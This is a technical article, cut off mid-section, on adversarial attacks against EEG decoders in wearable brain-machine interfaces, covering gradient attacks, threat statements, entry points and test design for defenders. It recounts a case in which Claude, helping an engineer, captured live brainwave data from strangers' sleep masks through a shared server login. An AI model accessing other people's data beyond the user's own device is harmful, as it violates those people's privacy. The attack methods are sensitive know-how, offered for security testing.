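# Adversarial attacks on EEG decoders in wearable brain-machine interfaces under physical constraints

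## How a wearable brain-machine interface reads EEG, and how its decoder can be fooled

A brain-machine interface (BMI) turns recorded brain activity into commands or assessments. Much of the literature calls this a brain-computer interface (BCI). Wearable versions usually rely on electroencephalography (EEG), which records tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp. A program called a decoder sorts each short stretch of the recording into a class, such as "left hand" or "seizure", and a device acts on the result, such as by turning a wheelchair, typing a letter or sounding an alarm.

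Many recent decoders are small neural networks. Someone who knows how such a network weights its input can compute an adversarial perturbation, a small signal that changes the network's output while leaving the recording almost unchanged to the eye. Zhang and Wu (2019) reported the first such attacks on EEG networks in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. How much these attacks matter for a headset in actual use depends on the recording hardware, the task and the structure of the network.

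### From the scalp to a command

The signal at the scalp is faint, usually 1 to 100 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt) at frequencies up to 30 Hz, according to *A Closed-Loop Ear-Worn Wearable EEG System*. Each channel records the voltage at one electrode minus the voltage at a reference electrode, so anything that disturbs a shared reference appears in every channel at once. Laboratory caps usually make contact through conductive gel. Consumer headsets mostly use dry electrodes or saline-soaked pads, which go on quickly. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* (Kosnacova, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that dry contacts have a poorer electrical connection and pick up more interference from movement.

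An amplifier then enlarges the signal. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Application and Development of EEG Acquisition and Feedback Technology*, describe a circuit that multiplies it by 1,000. A second stage then fits the signal to a range of 0 to 5 volts, and a filter removes frequencies too high for the converter. Newer wearables put the amplifier and converter on one chip. The board in *Miniaturized Wearable System for Multimodal EEG/ECG/EMG Sensing and Real-Time Physiological Monitoring* amplifies eight channels only 24 times, digitises them at 24 bits and 250 samples per second, and sends the data over Bluetooth.

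The converter's step size sets the smallest change a device can register. On the Emotiv Insight, a five-channel headset, one step is about 0.13 µV, far smaller than the brain's own signal. A change can therefore be large enough for the hardware to record but too small for a person to notice in the trace.

The table compares three laboratory recordings with four commercial headsets. The laboratory figures come from data sets that Lawhern, Solon and colleagues used to test the EEGNet decoder in their 2016 paper of the same name, and the headset figures come from Kosnacova and colleagues.

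| Recording or device | Channels | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, finger movement | 256 | 1,024 |
| Laboratory, P300 | 64 | 512 |
| Laboratory, motor imagery | 22 | 250 |
| OpenBCI Ultracortex Mark IV | 8 or 16 | 250 |
| Emotiv EPOC X | 14 | 128 or 256 |
| Muse 2 | 4 | 256 |
| MindWave Mobile 2 | 1 | 512 |

Consumer and research EEG devices have overlapping sampling rates but differ more in electrode coverage. According to *A scoping review on the use of consumer-grade EEG devices for research*, the Muse has two electrodes above the eyes and two above the ears, and the MindWave has one on the forehead. Neither has electrodes over the motor cortex or the back of the head.

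Signal quality can differ even between systems with the same number of electrodes. In *Evaluating portable EEG*, Epinat-Duclos, Rossignon and colleagues (2026) recorded the same 19 people with a consumer system, a wireless research system and a wired laboratory system, each with 32 electrodes. In a task where participants looked at faces, the researchers had to discard 29% of the stretches of recording from the consumer system and under 1% from each of the others. The brain's response to a face measured 4 to 5 µV on the consumer system and roughly 9 to 11 µV on the wired one (the paper's tables print millivolts, evidently a slip). A decoder often has to find a response of only a few microvolts, so the size of a perturbation should be judged on that scale.

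In each trial of the motor-imagery recording, a cue appears and the user imagines moving, say, the left hand. Software resamples the 22 channels to 128 samples per second, keeps frequencies between 4 and 40 Hz, extracts the two seconds that begin half a second after the cue, and rescales the values by a running average. This produces a grid of 22 channels by 256 time samples, or 5,632 numbers. From this grid, the decoder computes four probabilities, for left hand, right hand, feet and tongue, and the device acts on the largest.

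After rescaling, the numbers that reach the decoder are no longer in microvolts. If a paper on attacks gives a perturbation's size in the decoder's units, the corresponding voltage therefore depends on the rescaling. For example, Zhang and Wu subtracted the mean from their P300 data and divided by 10. If the recording was in microvolts, a perturbation of 0.1 in the decoder's units is 1 µV at the electrode.

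Many systems send the cleaned signal to a decoder on a computer, a phone or the cloud, but the decoder can also run on the headset. In *Near-Sensor Analytics and Machine Learning for Long-Term Wearable Biomedical Systems*, Wang, Ingolfsson and colleagues describe a motor-imagery network that fits in under 50 kilobytes on a wearable chip, takes less than 5 milliseconds per decision, and distinguishes two classes with 86% accuracy.

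### Three common tasks

In **motor imagery**, the user imagines moving a body part and the decoder infers which one. Imagined movement, like real movement, weakens rhythms at 8–12 Hz and 18–26 Hz over the sensorimotor cortex on the opposite side of the head, so imagining a left-hand movement weakens the rhythms on the right. The effect is small and varies between people and within one person. Lawhern and colleagues report that calibration usually takes 20 minutes.

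The **P300** is a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus that the person is watching or listening for. The timing varies, and *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives a window of roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds. A P300 speller flashes the rows and columns of a letter grid in random order. The letter the user wants is at the intersection of the row and column that evoke the largest P300.

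A light that flickers at a steady rate produces a rhythm at the same rate in the visual cortex, at the back of the head, called the **steady-state visual evoked potential** (SSVEP). An SSVEP speller gives each letter its own flicker rate and picks the letter whose rate matches the EEG. When Epinat-Duclos and colleagues flashed a red square at 6, 10 and 15 Hz, the response was 11 to 15 times as large as the signal at neighbouring frequencies on the consumer system, and 27 to 38 times as large on the wired system.

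A false signal has to differ from electrode to electrode to fool a motor-imagery decoder, because left-hand and right-hand imagery differ mainly in which side of the head changes. An SSVEP decoder compares frequencies, so a false signal at the right frequency may be enough.

### EEGNet, layer by layer

EEGNet is a compact convolutional network, so it slides short sets of weights, called filters, along its input. Lawhern and colleagues designed it to handle several tasks with little training data. It remains a standard baseline in work on attacks. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), for example, compare their own network with it in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*.

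The table follows the motor-imagery trial through a version with eight temporal filters and two spatial filters for each of them.

| Stage | Operation | Output | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal filters | 8 filters, each a quarter of a second long, slide along every channel | 8 × 22 × 256 | 256 |
| Spatial filters | 2 weighted sums over the 22 electrodes for each temporal filter | 16 × 256 | 352 |
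| Averaging | Mean of every 4 samples | 16 × 64 | 0 |
| Separable convolution | One half-second filter per series, then 16 mixtures of the results | 16 × 64 | 512 |
| Averaging | Mean of every 8 samples | 16 × 8 | 0 |
| Classifier | One weighted sum of the 128 values per class | 4 | 516 |

Another 80 weights belong to normalisation steps, which brings the total to 1,716. DeepConvNet, a larger EEG network in the same comparison, has 152,219.

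After training, one temporal filter may respond to rhythms near 10 Hz and another to slower waves. Each spatial filter then takes the output of a single temporal filter and combines the electrodes into one time series. This *depthwise* arrangement lets the network weight the electrodes differently for different frequencies. The network then applies a mildly nonlinear function and averages the result. The separable convolution summarises each of the 16 series over half a second, then mixes the summaries. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the 128 remaining values for each of the four classes, using different weights for each class, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities.

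The spatial filters are the part that matters most for physical attacks. If $x_c(t)$ is the signal at electrode $c$ after temporal filtering and $w_c$ is that electrode's weight, the filter's output is

$$s(t)=\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,x_c(t).$$

A perturbation whose temporally filtered value at each electrode is $\delta_c(t)$ shifts the output by $\sum_c w_c\,\delta_c(t)$. For example, suppose a filter gives an electrode on the left of the head a weight of +0.7 and one on the right a weight of −0.7. Adding one microvolt to both electrodes leaves the output unchanged, but adding it on the left and subtracting it on the right shifts the output by 1.4. The voltage change at each electrode is the same size in both cases, so the difference comes only from the pattern across the electrodes.

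Training limits the sum of each spatial filter's squared weights to at most 1. A perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ at each of 22 electrodes can therefore shift a filter's output by no more than $\sqrt{22}\,\epsilon$, about $4.7\,\epsilon$. Reaching that limit requires the right sign at every electrode. An attacker who can set each number in the decoder's input can choose those signs, but one working on a real head has less freedom because electrical activity spreads through the tissue and reaches many electrodes at once.

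A small network also depends heavily on a few of these filters. Lawhern and colleagues trained a version with four filters on P300 data, then set some of them to zero. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The intact network scored 0.905. Removing any one filter left the score at 0.87 or higher, but removing three particular filters lowered it to 0.71.

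### What makes a perturbation adversarial

Write a trial as $x$, its true class as $y$ and the decoder as $f$. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small signal, designed to cause an error, such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta(c,t)|\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every channel } c \text{ and sample } t.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It applies to the perturbation's largest single value, a measure of size called the max norm, or $\ell_\infty$. Zhang and Wu used this limit and added the perturbation between preprocessing and the decoder. A signal that enters at an electrode must still pass through the amplifier and the filters, which may weaken or reshape it.

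An adversarial perturbation differs from noise because it is designed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If there are $n$ inputs and the average weight has magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For the 5,632 numbers of the motor-imagery trial, that is $5{,}632\,\epsilon m$. If the weights are equal in size, noise of the same amplitude but random sign typically moves the sum by $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon m$, or about $75\,\epsilon m$, because most of it cancels.

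A decoder can tolerate ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network on images with random noise, and it still misclassified 86% of adversarial images. They attribute this vulnerability to the networks' largely linear behavior. That explanation fits EEGNet at least in part, since its temporal and spatial filters are linear and come before its first nonlinear function.

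### One step along the gradient, and many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means lowering a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, tells how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each input number. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

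$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters.

A toy decoder illustrates the step. It reads two time samples from each of two electrodes, A and B. It multiplies each of the four readings by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs "right hand" if the score is positive and "left hand" if it is negative. The true class is "right hand" and the budget is 0.5 µV.

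| Input | Reading (µV) | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Reading after FGSM (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sample 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.17 | 2.5 |
| A, sample 2 | −2.0 | 0.2 | −0.09 | −2.5 |
| B, sample 1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | +0.13 | 1.5 |
| B, sample 2 | 2.0 | −0.1 | +0.04 | 2.5 |

The original score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, which a standard logistic function converts to a 57% probability of "right hand". After the step, the score is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.25 = −0.2, so the probability falls to 45% and the answer changes to "left hand". FGSM lowered A and raised B. If it had lowered all four readings by 0.5 µV, the score would have dropped only to 0.2 and the answer would have remained "right hand".

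In a linear decoder like this one, FGSM finds the worst perturbation that the budget allows. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any number more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original trial.

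Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how thorough this search is. For each of five images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from image classifiers and is not a proof, but it is why testers treat PGD as a harder test of a decoder than FGSM.

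### Types of attack

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the decoder gives any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives the class the attacker chose. If the user imagines moving the left hand, an untargeted attack succeeds if the decoder outputs "right hand", "feet" or "tongue", but an attack targeting "feet" succeeds only if the output is "feet". With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted version of FGSM that replaces $y$ with the chosen class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for $t$ falls.

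FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and computing it directly requires the decoder's parameters. An attack that uses them is *white-box*. The attacker might be an insider, someone with a leaked or published model, or a designer testing the worst case. A *black-box* attacker lacks the parameters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who buys a commercial BMI, feeds it inputs and records its outputs. That person can train a substitute network on the recorded data, compute perturbations on the substitute, and rely on *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to work on another. Some papers add a *grey-box* category for an attacker who has the training data but not the model. Usage varies, so readers can't tell from "black-box" in a paper's title exactly what the attacker had access to.

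All of these are *evasion* attacks, in which the attacker alters the trials that reach an already trained decoder. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding a distinctive pulse to some trials and labeling them all "feet". The trained decoder may then work normally until the pulse appears, and output "feet" whenever it does. A defender has to look for such a backdoor in the training data and in the decoder's response to possible triggers, because a decoder that scores well against FGSM or PGD can still have one.

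## Who could interfere with a headset, where, and with what harm

Before testing a decoder, a tester has to decide what kind of attacker the test represents. The threat statement describes the attacker's aim (such as causing a missed seizure), what the attacker knows about the decoder, what the attacker can read or change, and where the false signal enters the chain.

A decoder can appear vulnerable or safe depending on what the attacker can control. Zhang and Wu's attacker works directly on the decoder's input and can set every number in every channel, which someone standing beside the user with a transmitter can't do. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020), from Wu's own group, describes the group's earlier attacks as "very difficult to implement in practice" because they needed an extra module in the processing chain, the start time of each trial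 and a different signal for every channel.

A threat statement should list read access and write access separately. Someone who can only read the EEG may learn private things about the user and can collect data for a substitute model, but can't change the decoder's decisions. An adversarial perturbation requires write access or some physical way of adding to the signal. Most of the consumer neurotechnology security failures that have made the news involved read access.

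Learning how a decoder behaves is often easier than gaining access to a victim's headset. An attacker can buy the same headset and query it to train a substitute model. Wu and colleagues report that this takes fewer queries if the attacker synthesises EEG trials close to the boundary where the decoder's output changes. Many BMIs calibrate the decoder to each user, though, so the decoder in a bought headset only approximates the victim's.

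### Points of entry along the chain

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Control over the signal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, electrodes and leads | Closeness to the user, or a route to the user's eyes or ears | Coarse, since one source reaches many electrodes | Distance and the headset's own filters |
| Circuit and firmware | Hands on the device or its supply chain | Up to every sample | Each device needs tampering, unless it happens at the factory or in an update |
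| Wireless link | Radio range and a way past any encryption | Every sample | Altered data must arrive on time |
| Phone or cloud software | A malicious app, an account or a stolen password | Every sample, if the access includes writing | Permissions |
| Model file and training data | Write access to storage or to the data supply | The decoder itself | Integrity checks and retraining |

An attacker at the electrodes needs no password but faces the most physical constraints. Any part of an outside signal that reaches an electrode and the reference equally cancels out. The rest must fall within the band the decoder uses, 4 to 40 Hz in the motor-imagery example. It must also be strong enough to make a difference alongside a brain signal of a few microvolts, but not so strong that it drives the amplifier out of range.

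A headset's hardware can make interference easier. Mathews and Kim (2026) note in *When Thoughts Go Digital* that the long leads and high-gain amplifiers of wired brain implants can act as unintended antennas, and the leads of a scalp cap raise the same concern. In *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers for Communication*, Dutta (2020) argued that electromagnetic noise at the right flicker frequency could make an SSVEP speller type a letter the user never chose, particularly on noisy consumer hardware. Dutta did not test this, but Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma later injected false EEG by radio in *Brain-Hack*. An attacker could also target the user's senses. *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022) reports experiments with small disturbances in what the user perceives.

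Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, give an attacker's range for precise fault injection as centimetres to roughly one metre, with basic tools costing under a few hundred dollars. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or electromagnetic surroundings so that it skips an instruction or fails a security check. The one-metre figure doesn't apply to planting a waveform that passes for EEG, which is a different task.

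An attacker who wants to tamper with the device itself needs physical possession of it at some stage, perhaps before the user buys it. Bagley and colleagues describe malicious circuitry that stays dormant until triggered, counterfeit devices, and altered firmware (the low-level software on the device). Their examples come from other industries and include network equipment that intelligence agencies intercepted in transit and fitted with monitoring hardware. Firmware is the better target in newer wearables, because it handles every sample after it is digitised and their single-chip design leaves little analogue wiring to tap beyond the electrode leads. The attacker would have little trouble storing one fixed perturbation for the motor-imagery trial, since 5,632 numbers at two bytes each take about 11 kilobytes, but knowing when the trial starts is harder.

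An attacker can gain similar control through the wireless link without possessing the headset. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts data between the headset and phone and can change it. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine data and sends it again later. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2019) reports demonstrations of both on the Emotiv Insight's Bluetooth link. Mathews and Kim also note a known Bluetooth weakness that lets an attacker force two devices to agree on a weak encryption key.

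INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2671* (March 2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that the Mendi V4 headset, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain rather than EEG, sends sensitive data over Bluetooth without encryption. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low (2.3 out of 10), describes it as difficult to exploit, and notes that the maker never responded. The flaw could let an attacker read the data, but falsifying it would still require taking over the connection.

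On the phone, the concern is third-party apps. Bonaci, Calo and Chizeck (2018) raised it early in *App Stores for the Brain*, noting that engineering practice offered guarantees for the performance and physical safety of BMIs but not their privacy and security. According to *Disease Detector* (2025), once a user has paired a consumer headset with a phone or computer, an app can collect the EEG without asking for further permission. Such an app can't necessarily alter what another app receives, so a tester should check whether it has write access.

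The model file is the one point where an attacker needs no contact with anybody's EEG. An attacker who copies the file gains white-box access to the model, and one who can overwrite it doesn't need perturbations. Tampering with the training data is a slower way to change the model. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that Interaxon, which makes the Muse, has trained a model on about 50,000 hours of EEG, and that Emotiv trains one partly on customers' recordings. A dishonest customer whose recordings are used for training could try to plant a backdoor. Nobody appears to have tried this on a commercial EEG model, and a few poisoned nights among 50,000 hours might have no effect.

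### Two looks at real products

The broadest analysis of wearable products is *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), which proposes a protective system called Argus. It covers the whole BMI system, from the head-mounted sensor to the mobile device and machine-learning software. The researchers built working attacks on products from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI, and found more than 300 vulnerabilities across six attack vectors, or types of route into the system. They warn that such attacks can leak a user's recordings or, at worst, let a remote attacker control whatever device the BMI operates.

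The three hundred flaws vary in severity. One that lets an attacker alter the EEG threatens a decoder more than a hundred that reveal a device's settings. The products also date from 2022 or earlier, and their makers may have fixed some of the flaws since. Still, the result shows that there are many ways to attack a wearable BMI without involving the neural network.

A case from February 2026 shows how little effort one of those ways can take. In *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*, the engineer aimilios (surnamed Hatzistamou, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves*) describes buying a mask that records EEG at 250 samples per second and can stimulate the muscles around the eyes with electric current. The mask kept losing its connection, so the engineer asked Anthropic's Claude to work out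 how it communicated. Every copy of the maker's app contained the same login for the company's message server, and that login gave access to the data of every device then connected.

About 25 devices were active, including some air-quality monitors and room sensors as well as masks. Claude captured a couple of minutes of live EEG from two masks worn by strangers, one of whom appeared to be in deep sleep. Anyone could have used the same login to send commands to the masks, including commands for electrical stimulation. The engineer doesn't report sending any commands, and informed the company but withheld its name.

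The harm that occurred was that a stranger saw two people's brain activity. The stranger could also have stimulated them. The account mentions no attempt to falsify anyone's EEG. The effort involved may be the more useful detail for a threat statement. Claude did most of the work in a single half-hour session with little guidance, so the assumption that only a specialist with weeks to spare could reverse-engineer a headset is outdated.

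### Medical devices

Medical decoders matter because their users often have no other way to correct a wrong output. In an assessment of consciousness, clinicians may ask a patient who shows no outward response to imagine moving a hand, then use a decoder to look for the matching change in the EEG. If a perturbation hid that change, the clinicians could mistake an aware patient for an unaware one, and the patient couldn't object. Someone who communicates only through a speller is in a similar position. Dutta gives the example of a user who means "no" while the speller outputs "yes", and argues that a speller needs authentication and resistance to attack before it can serve as an official channel of communication.

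An attacker might make a seizure detector miss seizures or raise so many false alarms that staff stop responding. The potential harm grows as clinics leave more of the monitoring to these detectors. The start-up Piramidal, working with Cleveland Clinic, built a detector that caught nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study, according to the Tom's Hardware report on EEG training data.

Gu and colleagues warn of malfunctions in wheelchairs and exoskeletons, where the user notices the error at once, though perhaps too late. Errors in a rehabilitation device can be harder to notice. One kind of device moves a patient's arm when the decoder detects imagined movement, and the therapy works by pairing the two. An attacker who made the device respond at the wrong moments could weaken the treatment over weeks, and the therapist might conclude that the patient was simply recovering slowly.

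Researchers infer these harms from what the devices control, and there is no public record of a patient harmed by an adversarial perturbation. Medical devices also have two protections that consumer products lack. Regulators review them before sale, and in many settings a trained person looks at the recording as well as the decoder's output, so an attacker must also avoid being noticed by that person.

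### Consumer devices

Consumer headsets have become a sizeable business. In *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, Bernáez Timón and Mahieu (2025) examined 271 companies devoted to neurotechnology and classed 153 as consumer firms. Nearly 64% of those 153, or about 98 firms, rely on EEG. These figures don't show how many headsets were sold, but the amount of EEG recorded gives some idea of use. Tom's Hardware reports that a November 2026 investigation by *Science* found that such companies hold tens of millions of hours of EEG.

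Headsets are also being put to new uses. Military Times reported in January 2026 that Neurable, which sells $500 headphones with EEG sensors in the fabric, had begun a $1.2 million project with the US Air Force to track service members' cognitive fitness. A wrong reading in the consumer product results in an unnecessary "Brain Break", but the same error is more serious if a commander relies on the score.

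Having fewer electrodes limits how much an attacker can achieve with a perturbation of a given size. If the perturbation is at most $\epsilon$ per electrode, it can shift the output of an EEGNet spatial filter by at most $\sqrt{4}\,\epsilon = 2\,\epsilon$ with four electrodes, compared with about $4.7\,\epsilon$ with 22. But fewer electrodes also reduce one of the obstacles that Wu's group listed, the need for a separate signal for every channel. On a one-channel headset, that obstacle disappears.

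Security varies widely between makers. Neurable told Military Times that it encrypts data in transit. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that most consumer devices lacked secure data channels in 2018, and that the ethicist Marcello Ienca believes this hasn't changed. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that four of the 57 companies in the *Science* investigation had no privacy policy, and eleven had one that covered only visitors to their websites.

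The law does little to reduce this imbalance. Bernáez Timón and Mahieu write that consumer devices are generally exempt from the safety rules and clinical trials that apply to medical ones, as long as their makers avoid medical claims. At the US federal level, only the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices covers neural data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). Several states have gone further. Mathews and Kim write that Colorado, for example, requires companies to secure neural data against unauthorised access. But privacy laws are an awkward fit for an attack that makes a tired driver look alert, because the attacker may not disclose any data.

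The harm consumers have suffered so far concerns their data. Besides the sleep mask case, Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* recounts that of Girardi, a Chilean user of the Emotiv Insight. Chile's Supreme Court found that Emotiv had violated the right to mental integrity by using recordings for research without express consent. It ordered the company to delete the data and barred sales of the Insight in Chile until Emotiv revised its policies. Attacks that change a wearable decoder's output have so far come from laboratories. Wu and colleagues infer the example of a drowsy driver who is classified as alert.

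### When a perturbation is worth the trouble

An attacker who controls the phone app can ignore the neural network and send the wheelchair a false command. Jamming the radio link or deleting the alarm would work as well, and neither requires a gradient. An attacker who wants disruption and doesn't care who notices therefore doesn't need an adversarial perturbation. A tester who assumes the attacker has full control of the software should explain why that attacker would use one.

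The usual reason to perturb the EEG rather than delete a seizure alarm is that someone may investigate why no alarm sounded. If the attacker deleted the alarm, an engineer can run the stored EEG through the decoder again, see that it detects the seizure, and conclude that somebody tampered with the system. If the attacker perturbed the EEG before the system stored it, the decoder misses the seizure again. A neurologist may see the seizure plainly in the trace, but the evidence suggests a poor decoder rather than tampering. Replaying EEG from a quiet night would hide the seizure from the neurologist too, though it might not match the video or heart recording from the hour of the seizure.

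A decoder's ordinary errors also help hide an attack. A decoder as accurate as Wang and colleagues' two-class network makes about 14 errors in 100 decisions, give or take three or four, so an attacker who adds three errors at well-chosen moments stays within the normal variation.

Sometimes the attacker can reach only the decoder's input, perhaps because the decoder runs on the headset or because a wheelchair accepts only commands with a valid digital signature. The wearer may also be the attacker. A driver whose employer monitors fatigue, for example, wears the electrodes all day but has no access to the software.

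A small perturbation budget makes sense where a clinician reads the EEG trace. Many consumer apps show only a score, so an attacker could use a much larger perturbation, limited mainly by the headset's checks for bad contact and movement. Testing these apps with a small budget would underestimate the risk.

### Two threat statements

Both devices below are invented, but their features are typical of real products. Each measure of an attack's success counts only stretches of EEG that the decoder classifies correctly without the attack, so the decoder's ordinary errors don't inflate the result.

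| | Medical: home seizure alarm | Consumer: alertness headband |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Eight electrodes; decoder on a phone; a neurologist reviews the stored EEG | Four electrodes; an app sends a delivery firm its drivers' alertness scores |
| Attacker | A person nearby who has broken the Bluetooth encryption | The driver wearing the headband |
| Aim | Targeted: "no seizure" during a seizure | Targeted: "alert" while drowsy |
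| Knowledge | Black-box: owns the same model, but lacks the patient's calibration | Black-box: sees only the final score |
| Access | Can read and change EEG in transit; can't reach the app or the alarm | Can touch the electrodes; can't reach the software |
| Point of entry | Wireless link | Electrodes |
| Physical limits | Must alter each packet before later ones exist | Signal must pass through the electrodes, amplifier and filters; no control over single samples |
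| What must not notice | The neurologist reading the trace | The headband's bad-contact warning; nobody reads the trace |
| Measure of success | Share of seizures caught without the attack that the alarm misses under it | Share of drowsy stretches scored "drowsy" without the attack that become "alert" under it |
| Harm | An untreated seizure (inferred) | A crash (inferred) |

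## Measuring a decoder's baseline weakness with gradient attacks

Testers usually begin by ignoring the limits that both threat statements place on the attacker. They compute a perturbation for each recorded trial, using full knowledge of the decoder and the whole trial, then add it to the decoder's digital input and count the errors.

This order makes sense because physical limits only take options away from the attacker. Only some of the perturbations within a given size budget could pass through a real scalp and amplifier, and the worst of these can't do more harm than the worst overall. A decoder that withstood every perturbation within the budget would therefore withstand every feasible one, and the tester could stop there. If the decoder fails, the result is a baseline for later tests. When a physically realistic attack then does little harm, the tester can use the baseline to tell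 whether the scalp weakened the attack or the decoder was hard to fool from the start.

The argument applies only to perturbations of equal size, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can use larger ones. A gradient attack may also miss the most harmful perturbation, so a decoder that withstands one attack may fail against a better one.

### Setting up the test

EEG trials from the same half hour share slow drifts, electrode contact and the user's mental state. If a tester shuffles all the trials and holds out a random fifth, the decoder is tested on trials very similar to those it was trained on. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends splitting the data by session, block or person. The problem is worse in diagnosis, because EEG also identifies the person. As *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) explains, a network can score well by recognising patients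 from its training data, without learning anything about the disease.

The mistake is common. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, cite a review of 63 deep-learning studies of clinical EEG, only 27% of which clearly avoided it. After training more than 100,000 models, including EEGNet, they also recommend a third set of data for final testing. Developers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, so the same data can't give a fair final score.

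The right way to split the training and test data depends on the product. If a headset calibrates to its user, the tester can train the decoder on a person's earlier sessions and attack it on a later one. If the headset has to work without calibration, the tester trains the decoder on everyone but one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person (*leave-one-subject-out*). A leaky split inflates the decoder's accuracy before the attack, which makes the attack appear more damaging.

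Testers should measure a decoder's clean accuracy themselves. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026), an open-source test suite for seizure detectors, ran a published detector with its original weights. The detector caught 57% of seizures in that pipeline, although its developers had reported 71%. Comparing its score under attack with the published figure would therefore have overstated the attack's effect by 14 percentage points.

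Plain accuracy also misleads when one class is much more common than another. In one data set that Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, used, there are five non-target trials for every target, so a decoder that always answers "non-target" is right 83% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracy of each class:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\text{correct trials in class } l}{\text{all trials in class } l},$$

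where $L$ is the number of classes. The decoder that always answers "non-target" gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%. That is the chance level for two classes, the score to expect from a decoder that ignores the EEG. For four classes it is 25%, and for six about 17%.

The budget should be in a unit that readers can interpret. Jia and colleagues set it as a share of the signal's standard deviation, from 0.01 to 0.05 for their white-box attacks. On a channel with a standard deviation of 10 µV, a budget of 0.01 is 0.1 µV, which is less than one step of the Emotiv Insight's converter. An attack that succeeds only at that size shows a weakness in the network, but an attacker at the electrodes could hardly deliver it sample by sample.

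Testing a single perturbation budget is rarely enough, because the useful result is the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Mohammadi and Zarei tried budgets from 0.01 to 1.0 in the detector's rescaled units. In one attack, even 0.01 raised false alarms from 17 a day to more than 240, and larger budgets changed little, so the detector's breaking point must lie below the range they tested. They also describe this attack as pushing the detector towards "no seizure", yet it made the detector report far more seizures, so a sign or a label is probably reversed. Checking that a targeted attack moves the output in the intended direction takes a minute and would catch this.

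FGSM is a quick first test, and PGD is a harder one. Jia and colleagues added AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD, and a third looks for the nearest point at which the decoder's answer changes. The fourth, Square, tries random block-shaped changes without using the gradient. A method like Square is worth including because some decoders are easy to fool even though their gradients don't help an attacker.

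Finally, the test needs a random-noise control of the same size as the attack. Zhang and Wu randomly added $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each number. This noise has the same largest value and energy as an FGSM perturbation and differs only in its pattern of signs. If it does as much damage as the attack, the decoder is fragile to noise in general, and an attacker wouldn't need a gradient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of large EEG models, also uses pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. Pink noise is a useful second control because much of the brain's signal is also at low frequencies, so a decoder's filters can't remove the noise as easily.

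### The first measurements, by level of access

FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it needs the trial's true class. Someone interfering with a headset in use doesn't know which hand the user is imagining. Zhang and Wu's *unsupervised* FGSM replaces the true class with the decoder's own answer, $f(x)$:

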